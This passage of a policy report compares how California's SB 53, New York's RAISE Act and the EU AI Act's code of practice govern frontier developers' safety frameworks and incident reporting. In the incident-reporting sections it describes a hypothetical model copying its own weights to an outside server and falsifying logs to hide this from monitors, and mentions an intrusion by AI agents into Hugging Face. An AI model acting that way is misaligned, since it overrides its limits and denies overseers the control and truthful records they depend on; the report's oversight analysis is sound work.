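- applying safeguards in response to those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
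- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards;
- updating the framework, including what prompts an update;
- protecting unreleased weights against theft or tampering;
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff follow these processes;
- managing catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

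This list would have forced some companies to write about topics their voluntary frameworks barely mentioned, such as internal use. A model can be dangerous before any customer has access to it, especially if it helps run the company's computers or write its code. A developer also breaks the law if it publishes a good framework and then ignores it.

The company still decides most of what matters within each subject. For example, one developer might set its biological weapons threshold at a model that can help a science graduate, and another at a model that can help someone with no scientific training. The first threshold would apply to a less capable model, because a graduate needs less help. SB 53 allows either. It does not specify which tests to run, how strong safeguards must be or how much risk is acceptable. It also does not require outside testing. A company must describe its approach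 to using third parties, but the law's text does not rule out using them very little.

No agency approves the framework's content, and the company only has to publish it online, not send it to the state. The attorney general could sue a developer whose document left out one of the ten subjects, because the law penalizes failure to publish a "compliant document". A suit over a document that covered all ten badly would be harder to win. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer follows its framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This gives some protection against a framework that misdescribes what a company does, but a company can still comply by honestly promising very little.

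A company may also remove passages from the published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself, and keep the full version for five years.

Every large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review that leads to no changes is lawful. If a developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law sets no standard for the justification, and the state cannot block the change.

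SB 53 bars cities and counties in California from adopting their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and cancels any they have adopted since the start of 2025. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A federal department that buys an AI system could therefore, in principle, agree to terms that override part of the state's rules for that developer.

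The Carnegie report on SB 53 (Ziosi et al.) lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law. But the state has few ways to make that choice binding. The Office of Emergency Services may adopt regulations that let companies meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard, but it has no general power to write rules about frameworks. Without new legislation, more detail would have to come from official encouragement, pressure from outside critics, or lawsuits over what counts as a compliant document.

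### Where New York departs from California

New York's RAISE Act copies California's framework duty almost word for word. From 1 January 2027, a large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework covering the same ten subjects. As in California, it must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The rules on redactions and false statements also match. A company that already has a framework for California can probably use most of it in New York.

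Governor Hochul had wanted this alignment. When she signed the original Act, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a note from the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended Act is more specific about what a framework must discuss but, like California's law, does not set a level of safety that the framework must achieve.

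The two laws still differ in places. For example, California asks a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while the New York State Senate's text requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Description of each subject | How the developer "approaches" it | "In detail", how the developer "handles" it |
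| Filing with the state before operating | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| General power to write rules | None | The new office may adopt rules to implement the Act |
| Agency approval of the framework | None | None |

The words "in detail" in New York's statute might make it easier to challenge a framework that consists of general statements. If a company writes only that it "applies appropriate mitigations" when a model reaches a threshold, it could argue in California that it has described its approach, however briefly, but in New York it would have to argue that this description is detailed. Neither the New York statute nor, so far, any regulation specifies how much detail is enough.

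A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the Act does not require the office to assess the company's safety before accepting the statement. The company gives its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, along with any other information the office chooses to require on the form. It also pays a share of the state's cost of running the regime. The office then publishes a list of the companies that have filed.

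The most important difference between New York's law and California's is that the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules. The Act authorizes the office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law, and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples are information after an incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. California's legislature would have to pass another law to make such changes.

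The limits of this power are less certain. The office could safely require companies to send in their frameworks, because the Act mentions this. It could also define "in detail", for example by requiring companies to name their tests and the scores that trigger each safeguard. That would be a plausible way to implement the existing duty, and it would remove much of the vagueness that SaferAI found. But if the office set the thresholds itself, or made frameworks subject to its approval, it would go well beyond reporting and publication. A developer could then argue in court that the office had exceeded its statutory authority.

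The department's record suggests that it may use the power actively. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar position in AI. Its 2017 cybersecurity regulation requires banks, insurers and other financial companies to assess their own risks, but also prescribes particular controls, such as requiring more than a password for some kinds of access. A similar approach to AI would let companies keep writing their own frameworks while the state set some of the minimum requirements.

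By December 2026 the office, formally the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), had done little of this. A November EconoTimes article described its work on registration and incident reports but mentioned no proposed regulation. By early December, less than a month before the Act takes effect, the office appears to have proposed no rule on the content of frameworks. Its deputy director, Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler.

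Politicians have suggested stricter requirements. In September Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for shutting down an AI system, Spangler reported, but this was not a formal proposal. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a more developed plan, a second bill that would give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors, and possibly limit the computing power that companies use. DIGIT cannot adopt this plan by itself because the legislature would have to pass it.

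Federal policy could also prevent New York from using its power. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his administration's preference for light regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the New York and California laws possible prime targets. The order does not by itself repeal any state law, though SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. If courts or Congress set aside the framework duties, the companies would again write their frameworks by choice.

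### When a company loosens its own rules

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that had governed the release of Claude Opus 4. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause training or withhold a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In version 3, Anthropic no longer committed to do this regardless of what its competitors did. It separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

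Anthropic's main stated reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that tests had often left it unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that the strongest security measures might be beyond the reach of any single company. It added some new duties, including regular public reports on the risks from its models.

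The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone gives up its influence over how others build the technology. But a promise to pause matters most when competitors are moving ahead, which is also when the pressure to continue is greatest. If the promise depends on what competitors do, it is much less useful to outsiders trying to predict the company's behaviour. In its grading, which covers version 2.2, SaferAI had already found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

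SB 53 was in force by then. If a company made a material change like this one to its statutory framework, the law would require it to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York will require the same from January 2027. Neither state would assess whether the reasons were convincing or whether the new rules were as safe as the old ones. Under Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, the company would have had to persuade an agency before the change took effect.

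The state laws do not require a waiting period either. On a plain reading, a developer could change its framework on 1 March, release a model under the looser rules on 2 March, and publish the change and its reasons as late as 31 March. The public might not learn of the looser rules until after the developer had relied on them. The developer would still have to publish a report on the new model at release, and a misleading statement in that report would be unlawful.

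A further difficulty is that Anthropic has two documents, the Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for SB 53 and published in December 2025. Stelling and colleagues graded the Responsible Scaling Policy because they found it more comprehensive. If only the compliance document legally counts as the company's framework, Anthropic can loosen the Responsible Scaling Policy without having to explain the change to the state. The attorney general might reply that both documents count, because the statute defines a framework by its contents, namely protocols for managing catastrophic risk. The statute does not deal with companies that have more than one such document, which gives developers a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that binds them.

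Another gap is that companies may be able to change a draft framework without explaining why. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final version of August 2025. Grok 4, released a month earlier, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. SB 53 requires companies to justify changes to a framework, but a company could argue that a draft is not yet a framework.

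A company can also write the flexibility into the framework in advance. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. If it used such a clause after the state laws applied, it could argue that it was following its framework, not modifying it, and so had no duty to publish a justification. If that argument held, only OpenAI's own promise would require it to announce the adjustment, and the state could enforce that promise only as part of the framework.

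## Rules written jointly under the EU AI Act

In the EU, lawmakers, independent experts, the Commission and the companies each write part of the safety rules. The AI Act imposes a few broad duties, and the code of practice turns them into specific commitments. The Commission's guidelines explain which models and companies the duties cover. A company that signs the code's safety chapter then writes a framework for its own models.

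| Layer | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act | European Parliament and Council | Binding on every provider they cover |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after comments from companies and others | Voluntary |
| Guidelines | European Commission | Not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them |
| Provider's framework | Each company | Signatories promise to follow it, and no agency approves it |

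### The duties in the Act

Article 53 covers every provider of a general-purpose model. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
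- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four duties for providers of systemic-risk models. They must evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on against cyberattack.

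These duties are binding but very general. Article 55 does not specify which dangers to test for or how much risk is acceptable, and it does not mention a safety framework. A company relying on the Act alone would struggle to tell whether it had done enough. Article 56 therefore directs the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail.

### The code and the guidelines

The code has three chapters. Any provider can use the transparency and copyright chapters to meet Article 53. The safety and security chapter covers Article 55, so it matters only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission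 to raise the threshold or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models.

Under the safety chapter, a company must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks from the model. It must always include four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
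2. It analyses each risk, partly by testing the model, and estimates how serious it is.
3. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria from its own framework.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and begins again at the first step.

The company must base its decision to develop, release or use the model on the outcome, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. It must also send the AI Office a report on the model before release.

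The guidelines mostly define who is covered. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, far more than most fine-tuning uses.

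The guidelines also treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, for example when a company relies on the model for processes essential to a service it sells. Without this interpretation, a company might avoid the duties by never offering the model itself to customers.

The Commission wrote the guidelines after a month of public consultation in spring 2025, with comments from member states. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a company that disagrees with the Commission's reading could challenge it there.

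### The framework each provider writes

A signatory's framework resembles the one California requires, but the code demands more of it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, list what it must contain:

- tiers of risk and the criteria for accepting a risk, with reasons for both;
- the safeguards the company would need at each tier;
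- an estimate of when its models will reach a higher tier than any so far;
- whether outsiders, including governments, influence decisions to go ahead with a model, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- how the company will update the framework.

The framework must also give a "high-level description" of the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, takes this to include how the company will meet every commitment, from identifying risks to securing the model.

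As in California, each company chooses its own thresholds, so two developers could set theirs at very different levels. But the code requires each company to justify its criteria and keep its framework "state-of-the-art". The AI Office can compare the frameworks it receives and ask why one company tolerates a risk that its competitors do not. SB 53 has no similar standard for California to apply.

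The two regimes also differ in who sees a developer's framework. A Californian developer publishes its framework, with redactions, and does not have to send it to the state. A signatory of the code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising the framework, but has to publish only a summary, and only "as necessary". European officials therefore learn more than Californian officials do, though the public may learn less in Europe.

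The AI Office has little time to react before a release. A company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing it. If a company notifies the Commission on 1 June and plans to release its model on 6 July, it must finalise the framework by 22 June. The AI Office might not receive the framework until 29 June, a week before the release, and the company does not have to wait for a reply.

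A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example after a serious incident. The assessment must cover any occasions when the company did not follow its framework, and why. Each update must come with a record of what changed and why.

These rules would make a framework harder to loosen than it is in California. If a signatory dropped its framework's promise to pause, as Anthropic dropped the one in its own policy in February 2026, the AI Office would learn of the change within five business days and could ask whether the new version was still state of the art. The answer would be debatable if competitors' frameworks contained no such promise.

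### How the experts drafted the code

The European Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says there were 13 of these experts and that more than 1,000 stakeholders contributed, including model providers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

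Participants joined four working groups, on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, a critical account of the process, puts each group at about 300 people. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote all the drafts. Participants could fill in a questionnaire on each draft, submit written questions and answer polls during online meetings. They could also ask to speak, but only ten preselected people spoke at each meeting.

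The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. Participants had until 30 March to comment on the third, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). That draft drew so much criticism that the process paused while the drafters consulted providers. The final version came out on 10 July, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May. Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that this was three weeks before the duties began to apply.

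Model providers had better access than other participants. According to MediaLaws, they attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, the AI Office and policymakers, while civil society groups, academics and independent experts were not invited.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the code met the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reported. The AI Board, which represents the member states, also confirmed that the code was adequate. Neither assessment made the code compulsory.

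The drafts and the Commission's opinion show a change in the treatment of key performance indicators (KPIs), which measure whether a commitment is working. One example is the share of serious incidents that a company reports on time. Under Article 56, the AI Office must aim for codes that include KPIs "as appropriate". The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left them out, strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and signalled that the final text would probably not include them either. The final code has none. The Commission accepted this in its opinion because companies were only starting to apply the code and varied in their capacity, but it encouraged them to develop KPIs later.

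The third draft does not say who wanted the KPIs removed. Companies had an obvious reason to want this, because numerical measures would make their performance easier to compare. But the chairs may also have decided that nobody yet knew what to measure in such a new field, which is close to the reason the Commission gave.

The number of safety commitments also fell, from 16 in the third draft to 10 in the final code. This drop does not by itself show that the code became weaker, because drafters can merge commitments without removing duties. For example, one commitment in the final code covers both keeping records and publishing summaries.

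### What signing does and does not do

Signatories to the code have less paperwork and gain legal certainty. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, not as having broken the code.

The Commission also promises more trust to signatories of the code in its guidelines, while companies outside the code can expect more requests for information (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories were expected to face smaller fines.

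Signing also gives a company a say in how the code works in practice. A task force of signatories, led by the AI Office, first met in January 2026 to coordinate on guidance, technical developments and research (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice*).

But signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 law amending the Act, confirms that codes of practice do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore still find that a company followed the code but did not comply with the Act. MediaLaws is wrong to say that signatories gain a "presumption of compliance", which would require the Commission to accept their compliance unless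 it could show otherwise.

### Who has signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* carries the official list of signatories. In September 2026 the position was as follows.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Aleph Alpha, Cohere, IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias |
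| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

The list of signatories has shrunk from 26 in August 2025 (Kroet, 2025) to 21 full signatories a year later. This probably matters little for frontier safety, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are all still on it. Many of the smaller signatories do not train models large enough to fall under the safety chapter. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

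A company that has not signed the code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright. The guidelines suggest that a company compare its own measures with those in the code and explain any gaps. Meta, for example, could submit its existing Frontier AI Framework, show which of the code's measures it covers, and argue that it achieves the same result as the others by different means.

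The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, has done similar work unofficially. It compared the policies of eight developers, including Meta and three Chinese companies that have not signed the code, with the code's measures on risk governance. An official comparison could go further, because the AI Office can demand documents that a company has not published.

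A company that doesn't sign the code has more freedom, but it must justify its own approach without knowing in advance whether the Commission will accept it. The code is also the obvious benchmark, so the company may end up doing much of what the code requires.

### What could replace the code

Under the Act, companies may rely on the code only until a harmonised standard is published. This is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. None appears to exist yet for general-purpose models. Unlike the code, a harmonised standard would give companies that follow it a presumption of conformity, but only for the duties it covers. For example, following a cybersecurity standard would not create a presumption that a company had adequately tested its model for dangerous capabilities.

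Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 117*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, adds that officials would first assess whether a standard is suitable. Much of the rule-writing would then pass from the independent experts to standards bodies. These are private organisations whose technical committees usually include industry experts, so the change might not reduce the companies' influence.

*Article 56* also lets the Commission impose common rules itself if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. The Commission would do this through an implementing act, a binding measure it adopts under the supervision of a committee of member states. It found the code adequate one day before the deadline, so it has not had grounds to use this power. But it must keep monitoring the code, and the wording seems to let it impose common rules if it later decides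 that the code no longer works.

The omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), left these arrangements largely intact. It did not amend Article 53, Article 55 or the power to impose common rules, but it did change who assesses whether a code is adequate. The Commission now does this alone, after taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. Previously the AI Office and the Board did it together.

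The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission never used this power on the 2025 code, but doing so could have been a quick way to extend the code to companies that refused to sign. Binding a company like Meta to the same detailed commitments would now require the Commission to find the code inadequate and write common rules, or the legislature to change the Act.

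### Complaints from critics and from industry

Critics say industry had too much influence over the drafting. MediaLaws argues that holding separate workshops for providers gave the most powerful companies an advantage, and that the tight schedule favoured organisations with staff to spare. A campaign group with two employees could hardly respond to three long drafts in five months as thoroughly as Google could. The working groups let hundreds of people comment on the drafts but not help write them.

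The main defence of giving companies extra access is that they did not write the code and that its chairs were independent. Article 56 of the Act also gives providers a special role. It lets the AI Office invite them and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". Providers also know best which tests and safeguards are feasible. These points justify consulting the companies, but they do not explain why critics could not attend the same workshops. The drafts rarely attribute a change to anyone, so it is hard to tell whether the extra access changed the text.

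Meta made the opposite complaint when it refused to sign in July 2025. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reported. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi.

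Kaplan's complaint has some basis in the Act, which does not require a company to forecast when its models will become more dangerous or to write a framework with tiers of risk. But under Article 56, codes should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks, so the legislature expected more detail than Article 55 contains. The code is also voluntary, so Meta can leave out any measure it considers excessive if it can persuade the Commission that it meets the Act in another way.

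How much freedom this gives Meta depends on which alternatives to the code the Commission accepts. If it accepts substantially different approaches, companies will have a real choice. If it accepts only close matches, the code will be compulsory in practice, and Meta will have a stronger argument that independent experts have written duties that the legislature did not.

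## Monitoring through the companies' own reports

Governments and the public learn whether a developer follows its safety rules mostly from the developer. The company monitors its own model, decides whether what it sees meets a definition, and publishes a report or sends one to an agency. Only the UK relies mainly on tests by government staff.

Reporting depends on the company's judgment at every step. The company decides how many of a model's actions to log and whether anyone reads the logs, and an incident that nobody notices never reaches a regulator. It also decides whether an event was serious enough to report, often by applying words such as "material" that two honest people could interpret differently. Finally, it chooses how much detail to include in the report.

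A company first works out for itself whether the law applies to it. In California and New York, that depends on the amount of computation used in training, which developers rarely publish. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers under California's SB 53 as of 26 January 2026. However, Anthropic had already published a framework for that law.

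### System cards before the laws

In the voluntary period, companies reported mainly through system cards or model cards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, included dangerous answers that an early version of the model had given. In that year's White House commitments, companies promised a public report on each significant new model, but with no deadline or penalty.

Companies used this freedom in different ways. In spring 2025, before any of the laws applied, Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first released the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was more than 100 pages long. No company had a general duty to tell a government when one of its models caused harm or escaped the company's control.

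### The three reporting systems

California, New York and the EU require reports on new models and on incidents. New York's duties begin in January 2027. The deadlines in the EU column come from the code of practice and bind only its signatories. Article 55 of the AI Act requires other providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but doesn't set a number of days.

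| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a new model | Transparency report, published by release | Same | Model Report, sent to the AI Office by release |
| Reportable event | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | "Serious incident" |
| Recipient of incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, the new office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
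| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate deadline |
| What the public sees | Transparency reports, and anonymised incident totals every year from 2027 | Transparency reports, and anonymised incident totals every year from 2028 | Summaries of frameworks and Model Reports, where necessary |
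| Models used only inside the company | Summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Same | No separate regular report |

### Reports on new models

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part and what else it did to follow its framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York requires an identical report. A system card that contains this information is enough, so a company that already publishes detailed cards has little to change.

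Neither state specifies how detailed the summaries must be. A company could describe a month of biology tests in two sentences and leave out the questions and scores. It also has some control over when a report is due. A "substantially modified" model needs a new report, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. A developer that improved a model through many small updates could argue that none of them required a report.

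Because the reports are public, outsiders can look for gaps by comparing a company's promises with what is on its website. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including assessments of loss of control. The group said OpenAI may have broken California's law (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Checking whether a published assessment is accurate is much harder, because the test records stay with the company.

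The EU's Model Report gives officials more to check. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the code, the company must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also supply every test result relevant to understanding the risks, along with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. An official who doubts a company's conclusion about biological weapons can therefore read some of the model's answers.

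The company may withhold information from the AI Office only if national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Customers could therefore have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full report. As with its framework, the company never has to publish more than a summary.

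### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. It can be any of four things:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

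Only the last of these can occur before anyone suffers harm. If a criminal group stole a model's weights but had not yet used them, the developer would have no duty to report the theft. An earlier version of the California bill would have required developers to report such thefts. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, found that lawmakers limited this duty to thefts that lead to physical harm.

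SB 53 also did not cover the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls that gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

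New York's original definition was broader. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that it included events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model autonomously doing something a user had not requested. A near miss could have qualified, so the state would have received earlier warnings but also more reports of events that turned out not to matter. The March 2026 amendment replaced this wording with California's.

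### One incident under different rules

Although the two states now share a definition, a company may have to report an event in one and not in the other. Suppose that in March 2027 a developer is using a frontier model to write code. It trained the model in Texas and uses it only in its California offices. The model copies its own weights to a server outside the company and falsifies the logs to hide this from the monitoring team. Nobody is hurt, but the company accepts that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

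The developer must report this to California because the model deceived the developer to evade monitoring. It does not have to report it to New York, because the final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not cover a model with no link to the state. If a team in Manhattan had helped to train the model, the developer would have to report to both states.

The deadlines would still differ. Suppose the engineers find the altered logs on 1 March, which gives them good reason to believe an incident has occurred, and confirm it on 20 March. New York's 72 hours start from that reasonable belief, so the report there is due by 4 March. California's 15 days start from "discovering" the incident, which SB 53 does not define. The California report is due by 16 March if finding the logs counts as discovery, or by 4 April if discovery requires confirmation.

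New York's earlier trigger makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. It also means the office will receive some reports of incidents that turn out not to have happened. Both states let companies amend a report when they learn more.

### The EU code's deadlines

The code sets a different deadline for each kind of harm. A company must send its first report within:

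- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model's copying of its own weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. If the model that copied its weights were also on the EU market, the developer would have until 6 March to tell the AI Office.

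The code gives a company longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach. It does not explain why, but a breach can spread while a company investigates, and it may take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

The EU also asks for more information than California does. In California, a company must report the date of the event, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, along with a "short and plain statement" of what happened. Later updates are optional, so the state might never learn the cause. A signatory of the EU code must update its report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of resolving it.

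The code also directs companies to look beyond their own systems for incidents, for example in police reports, news coverage, social media and research papers. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it identifies incidents but does not specify where it must look.

### Models used only inside the company

Both states require a transparency report only when a developer makes a model available to others. A company could use a powerful model internally for months, perhaps to write the code for its successor, without publishing anything about it.

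California and New York require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" and only has to inform the state, but in New York the state office must agree to the change.

Neither law sets a minimum number of assessments. A company that assessed its internal use once a year might have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters. But its framework must describe how it assesses these risks, and the company would break the law if it promised monthly assessments in the framework and then skipped them.

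In the EU, the Model Report must describe how the company uses the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. For its most capable models, a company must normally send an updated report at least every six months. But the first report is due only when the model goes on the market. The AI Office may therefore receive no report on a model that stays inside the company, unless the internal use counts as placing it on the market under the Commission's guidelines.

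### How California sorts and checks reports

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs an online portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents in confidence. Developers can also submit their internal-use summaries there, as Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains. The office must review developers' incident reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. It can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies.

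Nobody can obtain the incident reports or internal-use summaries through California's public records law. The office's annual report on incidents, which starts in January 2027, must be anonymized and combine information from different cases. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could easily identify one, so the office may have to leave out much of what researchers would find useful.

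SB 53 relies on public bodies to check companies' claims, but California has yet to settle much of how they will do it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report with Scott Singer as lead author, identifies how officials sort and prioritize incident information as one of the design choices California faces at the start of implementation. It also recommends that the state strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

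SB 53 does not itself give the Office of Emergency Services power to demand a company's logs, question its staff or inspect its computers. When the office receives a short statement that a model deceived its developer but did no damage, it may have little to check the statement against. The Institute for Law & AI argues that both the office and the attorney general need expertise to evaluate such reports. The office has begun to acquire some, as Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works there.

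### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know that a company has left something out of a report. California bars retaliation against any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53, to the government. It also protects "covered employees" who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

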